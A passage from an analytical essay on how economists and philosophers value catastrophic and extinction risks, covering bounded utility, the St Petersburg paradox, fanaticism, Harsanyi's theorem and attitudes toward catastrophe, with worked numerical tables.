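or 1/(1 + v) when γ = 2. With v = 6 this is the same seventh as before, but utility now stops falling there. Weitzman suggests 100 as a rough value for a human life and uses 1,000 to illustrate the value of civilisation or of life on Earth. The table shows the effect of this choice. The third column gives the share of consumption that society should give up to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of extinction. The last two columns give expected marginal utility for the thin-tailed and fat-tailed distributions of the earlier example, holding marginal utility constant below the floor.

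| v | Floor | Worth paying to avoid a 0.5% risk | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/7 | 2.9% | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1/101 | 33% | 6.8 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 | 83% | 6.8 | 420 |

Weitzman reports the 83 percent figure, and the others follow from the same formulas. In the first row, the thin tail gives the higher value, as Pindyck said it could. This is because the normal distribution makes moderate falls more likely and the floor removes the effect of deeper ones. In the last row, the fat tail makes insurance about 60 times as valuable as the thin tail does.

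If the catastrophe is measured by the deaths of people alive today, there is good reason to prefer a floor near the top of the table. Weitzman's figure of 100 compares the value of a whole remaining life with a single year's consumption. When people give up consumption in every year to avoid losing every year, the matching ratio is the value of a year of life to a year's consumption, which is about 6. Weitzman would reply that the end of civilisation is worse than the sum of individual deaths. He may be right, but then observed choices about safety provide no estimate of v, and the last row rests on a judgement about how much worse it is.

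He also warns that imposing a floor only replaces infinity with a large number that depends on an arbitrary limit. Millner answers that the limit need not be extreme. He adds a constant to consumption in the CRRA formula, which makes utility and marginal utility finite at zero consumption. In his example, with γ at 4, raising the constant from 0.4 percent of present consumption to four times present consumption lowers the value of insurance by a factor of about 100 million. Raising it further hardly changes the value. The value of insurance therefore depends heavily on the constant unless the constant is large, and a large constant has to be justified on other grounds.

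Millner also cites a theorem by Chichilnisky that if utility is bounded above and below, sufficiently improbable events cannot change which of two policies is better. He treats this as resolving the problem for choices between policies. But how improbable an event must be for the theorem to apply depends on where the bounds are. With a floor at 1/1,001, a 0.5 percent chance is still large enough to justify giving up most of what society consumes.

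A floor on utility is not enough to guarantee that expected utility is finite. CRRA utility with γ below 1 has a floor but no ceiling, and the Student-t distribution of growth has a fat tail for large gains too, which makes expected utility infinite. In *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, Arrow and Priebsch (2014) therefore propose utility functions bounded both above and below. They connect this property with Arrow's old hypothesis that relative risk aversion rises with wealth. CRRA utility has a floor only when γ is below 1 and a ceiling only when γ is above 1, so a function with both must be less risk-averse at low consumption than at high consumption.

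A simple function of the kind Millner considers shows what this does to the risk worth taking. Let

u(c) = 5 − 1/(c + 0.2)

Utility now runs from 0 at zero consumption to an upper limit of 5, so no life is worse than death. The value of a year of life is v = 5c + 1, which equals 6 at the American average, as before. It never falls below 1, so a year of life is always worth at least that year's consumption. The table compares the largest risks that are acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption.

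| Catastrophe | CRRA utility, γ = 2 | Utility with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Everyone keeps a tenth of present consumption | 10% | 25% |
| Everyone keeps a hundredth | 1% | 17.5% |
| Everyone keeps a thousandth | 0.1% | 16.8% |

The floor hardly affects the cutoff for extinction, which depends mainly on the ceiling and on v. It doesn't remove the wealth effect either. At ten times the American average, the extinction cutoff is 2 percent, compared with 1.4 percent under CRRA utility. But the floor greatly changes the acceptable risk of collapses that leave survivors. Lowering the added constant from 0.2 to 0.1, with v still 6 at the American average, reduces the acceptable chance of a fall to a hundredth from 17.5 to 10 percent, but reduces the extinction cutoff only from 16.7 to 15.5 percent.

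Real collapses would also kill people, since nobody can live on a thousandth of American consumption. Millner calls it absurd to let consumption fall to zero while ignoring the change in population. Economists could instead assign the utility of death to people who die and use the formula only for survivors, based on their remaining consumption. This would avoid applying the formula to consumption levels too low to survive on.

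### Several catastrophes at once

The discussion so far has assumed that society faces one danger at a time. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that evaluating dangers separately can lead to bad decisions even when every outcome is finite. In their simplest example, γ = 2 and two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption. If only one of them existed, society should give up at most 33 percent of its consumption, now and at that date, to prevent it. If the other is also coming, the figure rises to 40 percent, because people will be poorer and a further loss will hurt them more. To prevent both, society should give up at most 60 percent, which is less than the 80 percent found by adding the two separate figures.

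Suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption. Each measure passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since it is worth 40 percent of consumption. But welfare is −5 if society prevents neither catastrophe, −4.62 if it prevents one and −4.73 if it prevents both, so it should prevent exactly one. Once society has paid for the first measure, the second is worth only 33 percent of the remaining consumption, which is less than it costs.

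To find the best combination in general, let w be the largest share of consumption worth giving up to prevent a catastrophe, and τ the share that prevention actually costs. Martin and Pindyck convert both into utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

Society should choose the set of catastrophes that maximises

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

When society prevents several catastrophes, the benefits add while the costs multiply. If it is already going to prevent one catastrophe with benefit B₁, a second with benefit B₂ and cost K₂ is worth preventing only if B₂/K₂ exceeds 1 + B₁. If the second were the only catastrophe, the ratio would only need to exceed 1.

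Dealing with the worst danger first can also be a mistake. In another of their examples with γ = 2, preventing the first of three catastrophes is worth half of consumption and costs a third. Preventing either of the others is worth three eighths and costs a fifth. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first. Preventing all three would be better than preventing only the first, but the best plan is to prevent only the second and third.

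Testing each measure separately works under log utility, because a given percentage cut in consumption reduces utility by the same amount however much people have already given up. It is also a good approximation when all the measures together are small relative to the economy. The approximation can fail with many small measures as well as with a few large ones.

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven dangers, using numbers they stress are rough. Each danger is worth preventing when judged separately. With γ = 2, society should prevent all except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With γ = 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes, because higher curvature gives more weight to rare, severe losses. Their model uses CRRA utility, which has no floor at these values of γ, so it has to exclude catastrophes with very fat tails. With their climate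 figures, expected utility becomes minus infinity once γ reaches 5.

Their method converts deaths into lost consumption, but the same problem arises with extinction. Suppose γ = 2, v = 6, and society faces two independent extinction risks of 20 percent each. Society would give up as much as 55 percent of its consumption to remove either risk alone, and doing so costs 45 percent, so each removal passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But removing both leaves society worse off than removing neither. Expected utility is 3.84 if society removes neither risk, 4.15 if it removes one and 3.69 if it removes both.

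## Reasons to accept bounded utility and the difficulties it brings

An upper limit on utility can apply to one person's consumption or to the value of a whole outcome. Under CRRA utility with γ = 2 and v = 6, a year of life is worth 6 units at today's average American consumption and can never be worth more than 7. But a planner who adds up these utilities faces no limit on the total, which can keep growing with the number of people who ever live. A trillion years of life, for example, can be worth up to 7 trillion units.

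The limit on the utility of consumption is enough to produce Jones's low cutoffs. The claim that the value of the whole outcome is limited, however many people ever live, is much stronger. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) notes that someone might think a single life can add only a bounded amount to the value of the world and still have to decide how to value a vast number of lives.

### The St Petersburg gamble

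The oldest argument for a limit on utility comes from a coin game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected winnings (1/2 × 2, then 1/4 × 4, and so on without end), so the expected winnings are infinite. Yet the player has a three-in-four chance of winning $4 or less, and hardly anyone would pay a fortune to play.

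According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the St. Petersburg problem in 1713 with a die, and Cramér restated it with a coin in 1728. Cramér suggested that 20 million coins are of no more use to a sensible person than 10 million, which puts a ceiling on utility. He also showed that the game has a finite value without a ceiling if utility grows with the square root of money. Ten years later, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that utility grows with the logarithm of money. Someone with log utility and no other wealth would value the game at $4.

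Karl Menger showed in 1934 that these solutions fail if the prizes grow faster. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example with prizes of $10², $10⁴, $10⁸ and so on. With logarithmic utility, these prizes are worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, so expected utility is infinite again. The same method produces infinite expected utility for any utility function without a ceiling, because some prize is always large enough to make up for its lower probability. Expected utility stays finite for the function with γ = 2, since no set of prizes can raise it above 7.

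*Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) disputes Menger's conclusion and attributes it to a questionable step in Bernoulli's mathematics. Log utility falls to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero, so a player with log utility will refuse any ticket price that might leave them with nothing, however large the prizes, but will pay any lower price. This exception does not protect against gambles on a dangerous technology, because the utility of death in those gambles is zero rather than minus infinity.

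The argument assumes that every gamble should have a finite value. The prizes need not be money, and any positive probability that the offer is genuine makes the game's expected utility infinite, so it can't be dismissed, as some critics do, because no bank could pay. A better reason to find the game troubling is that it is worth more than any prize it could offer, so someone who has just played would always give up their winnings for a new ticket.

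### The argument from the axioms of choice

*Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) states Arrow's theorem, under which any utility function that meets the conditions of expected utility theory is bounded above and below. The bound comes from the continuity axiom, which requires that if B is better than A but worse than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

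Suppose utility had no upper bound. Let A be $1, B be $2, and C be a St Petersburg gamble with infinite expected utility. Any chance of C, however small, makes a gamble between A and C infinitely valuable and so better than B. With no chance of C, the player gets A, which is worse than B. No gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, so continuity fails.

This proof works only if people must rank gambles with infinitely many possible prizes. Log utility satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of expected utility when each gamble has finitely many prizes. Their theorem does not cover the infinite case, as the forum post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out. Leonard Savage's axioms do imply a ceiling on utility. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces this to his assumption that people can rank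 every possible assignment of outcomes to events, even when there are infinitely many events. Another forum post, *utility need not be bounded*, considers this a defect in how Savage's axioms handle infinite games and revises them to allow unbounded utility.

A stricter form of continuity requires a ceiling on utility even for simple gambles. A 1 in n chance of a prize worth n units of utility always has an expected utility of 1, even as n grows and winning becomes almost impossible. If the gamble's value should approach that of winning nothing, then prizes worth n units cannot exist for every n. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (2023) calls it a serious problem that natural conditions of this kind exclude the square root and logarithmic utility functions that economists routinely use.

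*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) offers an argument that depends less on mathematical convenience. Lin values every dollar equally and holds a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate but identical game and to add $100. The trip to make the swap costs only $50, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won.

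Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. According to this principle, if one option is at least as good as another given every possible answer to some question, then it is at least as good before anyone knows the answer. Most decision theorists accept this for questions with finitely many answers, and Russell and Isaacs argue that some of the strongest reasons for accepting it apply equally when there are infinitely many. But they remain unsure, because the principle also rules out preferences that seem reasonable, such as being willing to give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, provided that the life would be long enough.

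Their principle still allows some things to be infinitely better than others. A society could avoid Lin's difficulty by ranking survival above any amount of consumption, but it would then refuse even a one in a trillion risk of extinction for unlimited wealth. Ruling out such a ranking requires a further axiom, closely related to continuity, which Russell and Isaacs reject as a requirement of rationality. The axiom does describe how people treat their own lives, since workers accept a slightly higher chance of death for a few hundred dollars a year. Anyone who accepts both the principle and the axiom must also accept that utility has a ceiling.

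These arguments bound the utility function of whoever is choosing. If a person must satisfy the axioms when gambling with their own consumption and years of life, the value of that person's life is bounded. If a planner must satisfy them when gambling with whole populations, the value of the whole outcome is bounded too. Someone could accept the axioms for individuals and reject them for planners, but would need to explain why planners should be allowed to be less consistent. None of the arguments helps to estimate how high the bound is.

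### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

Many people find a ceiling on utility plausible because of how they judge long shots. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises the game theorist Robert Aumann's argument that unbounded utility has an absurd consequence. For any probability, however small, there would be some prize so good that people should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, even though losing would leave them far worse off.

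Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that this conclusion is hard to avoid. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

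Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure gain for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. A timid theory sometimes permits turning down an arbitrarily large increase in a prize to avoid a tiny drop in the probability of winning it. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Under expected utility theory, a theory is timid if utility is bounded and reckless if it is not.

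The judgement against long shots may be unreliable. Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000, which suggests that people do not grasp how much better a very large prize is. Wilkinson cites studies in which many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. If people ignore probabilities of 1 percent, their reactions to probabilities of one in a trillion are weak evidence that utility is bounded.

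### What a ceiling costs

Suppose that a further T years of life are worth T/(T + 100), which never exceeds 1. Someone with this utility function would accept the devil's first five trades and reach 100,000 years, then refuse every later trade. The sixth offers a million years for a 0.1 percent reduction in the probability, but at 100,000 years they already have 99.9 percent of the greatest possible value. A lower or higher upper bound would only change where they stop.

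Beckstead and Thomas give an example that involves no small probabilities. A fair coin decides between a very long happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. One option offers 10¹⁰ happy years on heads. The other offers 10⁸⁰, but adds one second to the misery on tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is close enough to the upper bound, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra years.

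They raise a similar problem for saving lives. A device has a 10 percent chance of operating, and if it operates it saves 1,000 people. An improved device saves 10,000 people when it operates, except that 1 percent of those times it malfunctions and saves only 999. That looks much better. After 1,000 changes of this kind, each saving ten times as many people when the device works properly and one fewer when it malfunctions, the device saves an astronomical number of people with probability 9.9 percent and nobody otherwise. Anyone who prefers the original device to this final one must reject at least one of the changes. That means treating one more death in a rare malfunction as more important than saving ten times as many people in a case 99 times as likely.

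A ceiling on the value of whole outcomes also makes decisions depend on people nobody can affect. Let X be the total utility of everyone, and let the value of an outcome be X/(X + 1). Suppose humanity's future is worth 1 unit of utility, and a technology would either raise this to 10 or cause extinction. If nobody else exists, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 45 percent. If a distant galaxy contains beings whose lives add 99 units, the cutoff rises to 89 percent, because extinction would then remove only a small part of the total. If nobody else exists but humanity's future is worth 100 units and the technology would raise it to 1,000, the cutoff is 0.9 percent. A planner who adds up utilities would accept a risk of up to 90 percent in all three cases.

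Even with a ceiling on utility, unlikely possibilities can dominate a decision. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that past generations hid a terrible history. Suppose, using the same formula, that the total is 999 units if the records are accurate and 1 unit if they are false, and that there is a 1 percent chance they are false. A small benefit to one person that arrives only if the records are false then counts as much as the same benefit to about 2,500 people that arrives only if they are accurate. The planner would therefore neglect nearly everyone alive to prepare for the unlikely case that the records are false.

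Theories with unbounded utility also have problems with distant events. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, considers a lottery W that creates 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities, but each possible outcome has one life fewer, so W is better than either. If distant events are irrelevant, then two copies of W, one here and one in another galaxy, must be better than X here and Y there. But Russell arranges the coin tosses so that X and Y together always create exactly as many lives as the two copies of W. When W creates 2 lives, for example, one of the other lotteries creates 1 and the other creates 3. The two combinations are therefore equally good, so the claim that distant events never matter leads to a contradiction.

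Wilkinson's most forceful objection to a ceiling on utility concerns ignorance of the past. Suppose someone who rejects recklessness does not know how much good and bad there was in the ancient Indus Valley. They can be forced to prefer a risky option to a safe one now, while knowing that they would not prefer it after learning the facts, whatever those facts were. Russell replies that this objection relies on a principle that itself excludes recklessness. If nobody should prefer an option that they know they would not prefer after learning the facts, whatever they learned, then St Petersburg gambles are unacceptable, for much the same reason that Lin's trip was a mistake.

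Russell describes several bounded theories that avoid dependence on distant facts, but each has a drawback. One adds a bounded utility for nearby outcomes to a bounded utility for distant ones. Distant events then make no difference to local choices, but once the utility of distant outcomes is near its upper bound, no improvement there can make up for a large loss here. Another gives n happy lives a utility of −2^(−n). Adding a known number of lives elsewhere multiplies every utility by the same factor and leaves the cutoffs unchanged. But if the formula also covers lives worse than nothing, it has no lower limit, so small chances of terrible outcomes dominate, as they do in the catastrophe models without a lower limit. Russell considers all the consistent options strange and does not choose between them.

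### Is log utility's willingness to gamble a reason to reject it?

Jones finds it unappealing that a planner with log utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. But an economist who chooses a higher γ for this reason has partly assumed the conclusion, so a low cutoff then provides no new support for caution.

How serious this problem is depends on the size of the potential gain. With v = 6, a planner with log utility accepts a 99 percent risk of extinction only if success multiplies consumption by about 10²⁵⁸. The observable universe contains fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ atoms. A 90 percent risk requires a multiple of about 3 × 10²³. No technology could plausibly deliver either increase, so refusing such gambles is weak evidence about how to value realistic gains.

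There may still be reason to believe that utility has some ceiling. Suppose utility follows the logarithm until consumption reaches a million times its present level and is constant after that. This function avoids the St Petersburg paradox and has the ceiling that Arrow's theorem requires. To satisfy his axioms, it would also need a floor at very low consumption. Yet the planner would still accept a risk of up to 70 percent for a million-fold gain, and the cutoff for doubling consumption remains 10.4 percent. Rejecting unbounded utility is therefore not an argument for γ = 2, which gives a cutoff of 7.7 percent for a doubling and at most 14.3 percent however large the gain.

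An objection to log utility based on smaller prizes matters more in practice. The same planner accepts a 50 percent risk for a 400-fold rise in consumption, which growth of 10 percent a year would produce in 63 years. Someone who finds this unacceptable has good reason to doubt the formula, but they are judging almost the same decision that the model is supposed to inform. Economists have little other evidence about gains of this size, so they should not ignore such judgements, but they should treat them as an input to the model rather than as confirmation of its results.

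### Which limit matters for a risky technology

The 14.3 percent cutoff for unlimited consumption assumes only that the utility of consumption has a ceiling, because population cancels out when the same people live equally long with or without the technology. The value of humanity's whole future need not be bounded.

How much risk longer lives justify depends on whether the value of a lifetime also has a ceiling. If a life of T years is worth T/(T + 100) and people now expect to live 100 years, the largest risk worth taking to double everyone's lifespan, without discounting, falls from 50 to 25 percent. Living forever would then justify a risk of at most 50 percent, instead of any risk short of certain death.

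The value of the total matters most when the technology would allow many more people to exist. Suppose that it would multiply total utility by k, and that the value of an outcome has the bounded form X/(X + K), where K is a constant. If s is the share of the maximum value that society will reach without the technology, the risk cutoff is

p* = (1 − 1/k) × (1 − s)

The factor 1 − 1/k is the cutoff for a planner who adds up utilities without limit. With a ceiling, the cutoff is this factor multiplied by the share of the maximum that society has not yet reached. The table shows the results if no one exists elsewhere.

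| If the technology works | No limit on total value | Half the limit reached without it | 99% reached without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited consumption, same people (γ = 2) | 14.3% | 7.1% | 0.14% |
| Ten times as many people | 90% | 45% | 0.9% |
| A million times as many people | 99.9999% | 50% | 1.0% |
| An unlimited number of people | Any risk short of certainty | 50% | 1.0% |

A ceiling on consumption does not restrain a planner who expects the technology to create vast numbers of people. To avoid the very high cutoffs, the planner must either limit the value of the total or decide that creating more people is not a reason to take risks.

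Unlimited value has the opposite effect when future people would exist and prosper without the technology. Suppose the technology would raise the utility of a year from 6 to 7 for the present generation, while N later generations of the same size would reach 7 anyway. The cutoff is then 1/(7 + 7N), which is 14.3 percent with no later generations, 0.14 percent with 100, and 1 in 7 million with a million. As N grows, a planner who counts all generations equally will refuse almost any risk taken to benefit people alive now.

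A single ceiling on total value makes this planner even more cautious, because it also reduces the value of the present generation's gain. A separate ceiling on the value of later generations, similar to Russell's division between near and distant outcomes, makes the planner less cautious. If later generations together count for at most 70 units, the cutoff cannot fall below 1/77, or 1.3 percent. But a million later generations would then matter hardly more than a thousand would.

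A ceiling on total value can also conflict with the interests of everyone affected. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) shows that applying bounded decision theories to the sum of people's welfare can lead to choices that are better for no one and worse for some. In the table's example, a technology would give everyone unlimited consumption at a 10 percent risk of extinction. It would raise each person's expected utility from 6 to 6.3, so everyone has reason to accept it. A planner for whom total value is already at half the limit accepts a risk of at most 7.1 percent, and so refuses on their behalf. The general argument for adding up individual utilities in Harsanyi's theorem rests on the requirement that a planner should not overrule everyone in this way.

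## From individual attitudes to a collective decision

Economists who add up everyone's utility rely on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. He showed that a planner who chooses rationally and never overrules a unanimous population must rank options by this sum. Such a planner must treat the risk of one shared catastrophe the same as separate risks with the same expected number of deaths, which many people find unacceptable.

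### Harsanyi's theorem

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) sets out three premises under which a planner must rank gambles by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. The first two are that each person ranks gambles by expected utility and that the planner does too. The third is that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, the planner ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if it is also better for someone. Economists call this third premise the ex ante Pareto principle, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows how the gamble turns out.

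The adding comes from a simple comparison. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob live. Under one arrangement both live on heads and both die on tails. Under another, only Ann lives on heads and only Bob lives on tails. Each of them has an even chance of living either way, so the planner must rank the two arrangements equally. If W is the planner's utility and W(both die) is zero, then

½ × W(both live) = ½ × W(only Ann lives) + ½ × W(only Bob lives)

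The value of saving both is therefore the value of saving Ann plus the value of saving Bob.

The premises don't determine how much weight each person's utility gets. Suppose Ann has a γ of 1 and Bob a γ of 3, so that their cutoffs for doubling American consumption are 10.4 and 5.9 percent. The planner's cutoff can lie anywhere between these figures, depending on the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This puts everyone on the same utility scale, but it also implies that everyone has the same attitude to risk, which they find incredible.

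Amartya Sen objected that the numbers Harsanyi adds come from choices between gambles and need not measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the objection but think the theorem still links how people should treat risks to their own well-being with how a planner should weigh the well-being of different people. The planner should give priority to those who are badly off if people should avoid playing double or quits with their own well-being, but should simply maximise total well-being if people should be neutral about such gambles.

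Because the planner adds utilities, the cutoff also doesn't depend on the size of the population when everyone is alike. For N people with utility u now and U if the technology works, accepting is worth (1 − p) × N × U and refusing is worth N × u. N cancels, so the 7.7 percent cutoff for doubling American consumption at γ = 2 is the same for a village and the whole world. This assumes that the number of people is the same with and without the technology, as Harsanyi's theorem does. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) argues for adding utilities even when the size of the population can change.

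### One shared catastrophe or many separate deaths

Jones's planner is indifferent between a 10 percent chance that everybody dies and the certain death of a random 10 percent of the population. The coin tosses for Ann and Bob show that anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises must be indifferent too, because each person's chance of dying is the same either way.

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same average. To compare the main positions, they adapt an example from the economist Peter Diamond. With Ann and Bob as the two people, it offers three arrangements:

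- Shared fate: both live on heads and both die on tails.
- Fair lottery: one of them dies, and the coin decides which.
- Fixed victim: Bob dies whatever the coin does.

A planner who adds utilities is indifferent among these cases, because one death is expected in each. Diamond objected in 1967 that the fair lottery is better than the fixed victim, because it gives Bob a chance. A planner can account for this by giving extra weight to people with poor prospects, for example by adding the square roots of expected utilities. If life is worth 1 and death 0, the fixed victim then scores 1 + 0 = 1, while the fair lottery scores 2 × √0.5, or 1.41. Shared fate also scores 1.41, because each person has the same chance of survival as in the lottery. Diamond's objection therefore matters for dangers that fall on particular people, such as the neighbours of a power plant that serves a whole region,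 but it gives no reason to treat extinction as worse than random separate deaths.

Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that fairness can conflict with avoiding catastrophe when risks are independent. Suppose Ann faces a 20 percent risk of death and Bob faces none, so they cannot both die. If a policy instead gives each of them an independent 10 percent risk, the expected number of deaths stays at 0.2, but there is now a 1 percent chance that both die. Anyone who prefers the equal split accepts a more catastrophic distribution of deaths. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that real catastrophes rarely involve independent risks and works out when the conflict persists for correlated ones. For Jones's pair of gambles, the conflict disappears because everyone faces a 10 percent risk under both.

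Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, argues that the planner should look at how people end up. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have a utility of 2 for sure, or a coin toss can decide which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. Each is indifferent beforehand, but the planner knows that the toss will leave them unequal, and a planner who dislikes inequality can reject it for that reason. If the toss instead gives both of them 4 or both of them 0, no inequality can arise, and Fleurbaey thinks the planner should respect their shared indifference.

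For each possible outcome, his method finds the level of utility that would be as good as the outcome's distribution if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value of these levels. If outcomes are compared by the average square root of people's utilities, one person having 4 and the other 0 is as good as both having 1, because (√4 + √0)/2 = 1 = √1. The unequal coin toss is therefore worth 1, while the sure option and the equal coin toss are both worth 2.

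The table applies these criteria to the three arrangements. It adds a formula from Bommier and Zuber that Rheinberger and Treich discuss, with its parameter set to produce catastrophe aversion. The scores can be compared only within a column.

| Arrangement | Sum of utilities | Priority for poor prospects | Fleurbaey's method | Catastrophe-averse formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
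| Fair lottery | 1 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Fixed victim | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

Fleurbaey's planner prefers the shared fate because it leaves nobody worse off than anybody else. The planner would therefore rather face a 10 percent chance of extinction than lose a random tenth of the population for certain. With square roots, the certain loss is as bad as a 19 percent chance of extinction.

That conclusion will seem perverse to anyone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad. Fleurbaey suspects that this intuition comes from concern for later generations, and says that the planner should count them among the people affected. Doing so can reverse the ranking. Suppose 100 generations of normal size would follow this one, even if a tenth of the current population died. The certain loss is then a tenth of one generation, while the expected loss from a 10 percent chance of extinction is a tenth of 101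 generations. In Jones's model the two remain equal because births are proportional to population, so a society that loses a tenth of its people has a tenth fewer people in every later generation. Jones's equal treatment of the two risks thus depends on an assumption about recovery as well as on Harsanyi's premises.

A planner who is averse to catastrophe for its own sake has to overrule people's interests. If the planner strictly prefers the certain death of a random 10 percent of the population to a 10 percent chance of extinction, the planner would also accept the certain death of slightly more than 10 percent to avoid that chance, which raises everyone's risk of dying above 10 percent.

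Fleurbaey's method has a different drawback, because the welfare of unaffected people can change a decision. If Bob has 2 for sure and only Ann gambles between 4 and 0, the method rejects her gamble, though it accepts the same gamble when both take it together. If Bob's utility were different, the method might accept Ann's gamble. Bob might be a past generation, so a decision about the future could depend on how well the dead lived. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that methods of this kind can avoid this dependence only if they add utilities or take a special multiplicative form.

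### Are people averse to catastrophe?

In 1968, Thomas Schelling gave a reason for preferring a shared fate. If a family of four must choose among four aircraft, and one has a defect but no one knows which, they should all take the same one. Each person's risk is the same however they divide, but flying together nearly eliminates the chance that any of them will be left grieving for the others. The American president and vice president, by contrast, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive.

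Most experiments have found that people side with the family. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. People accepted the more catastrophic distribution in 13 of them and avoided it in three, and the other three were mixed. In a survey about the London Underground, for example, 67 percent of 222 respondents thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20 percent thought the single accident was worse.

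Some of this evidence reflects attitudes to fairness more than attitudes to catastrophe. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses gave everyone a 10 percent risk of death, while unequal doses gave half of them a 5 percent risk and the other half 15 percent. All but one respondent chose equal doses. That option counts as more catastrophic because the number of deaths varies more, but its standard deviation is 3.0, compared with 2.96 for unequal doses, which is too small a difference for anyone to notice.

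Wording also affects people's choices. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 people. When they described the options in terms of deaths, 78 percent chose a gamble in which everybody might die. When they described the same options in terms of lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain outcome. Even similar questions have produced opposite answers. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in a technical note also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, asked whether one unidentified person out of 100 should die for certain or each of the 100 should face a 1 percent risk. Of 118 respondents, 100 chose the certain death. When Keller and Sarin repeated the experiment, 42 out of 53 chose the gamble.

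Officials and people asked about nuclear accidents were more cautious. A study of 22 senior French administrators and a survey about the risks of nuclear power both found strong catastrophe aversion. Some European safety rules also build in this attitude by limiting how often accidents of a given size may happen. If the limit falls with a slope of 2 on a logarithmic chart of frequency against deaths, accidents that kill at least ten times as many people must be 100 times as rare.

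These findings transfer poorly to extinction. Most of the studies concerned the deaths of fewer than 1,000 people, in a society that would carry on afterwards. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million people deserves priority over the certain loss of 200, because losing most of a country is more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. His argument depends on the disaster being that large, so people's preferences about train accidents are not evidence against it.

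### Rich and poor decide on a 5 percent risk

People who agree about catastrophe can still disagree about a technology because they differ in wealth. Suppose a society has three groups of equal size, whose members consume half, one and ten times today's American average, respectively. A technology would double everyone's consumption at a 5 percent risk of extinction. With γ = 2, the highest risks the groups would accept for this gain are 16.7, 7.7 and 0.7 percent.

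| Consumption | Utility if society refuses | Expected utility if it accepts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 5.00 | 5.70 | +0.70 |
| Average | 6.00 | 6.18 | +0.18 |
| Ten times the average | 6.90 | 6.60 | −0.30 |

A majority accepts the technology, two groups to one. A planner who adds utilities also accepts, because the gains total 0.88 and the losses 0.30. The planner's cutoff of 8.0 percent is an average of the three groups' cutoffs, weighted by each group's utility if the technology works.

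Majority voting and adding up utilities can give different answers, because a vote does not reflect how much each person stands to gain or lose. If the rich were 55 percent of the population and the other two groups were equal in size, a majority would vote against the technology, but the sum of utilities would still be higher with it. If there were no poor group and 55 percent of people had average consumption, a majority would vote for the technology, but the sum would be lower with it.

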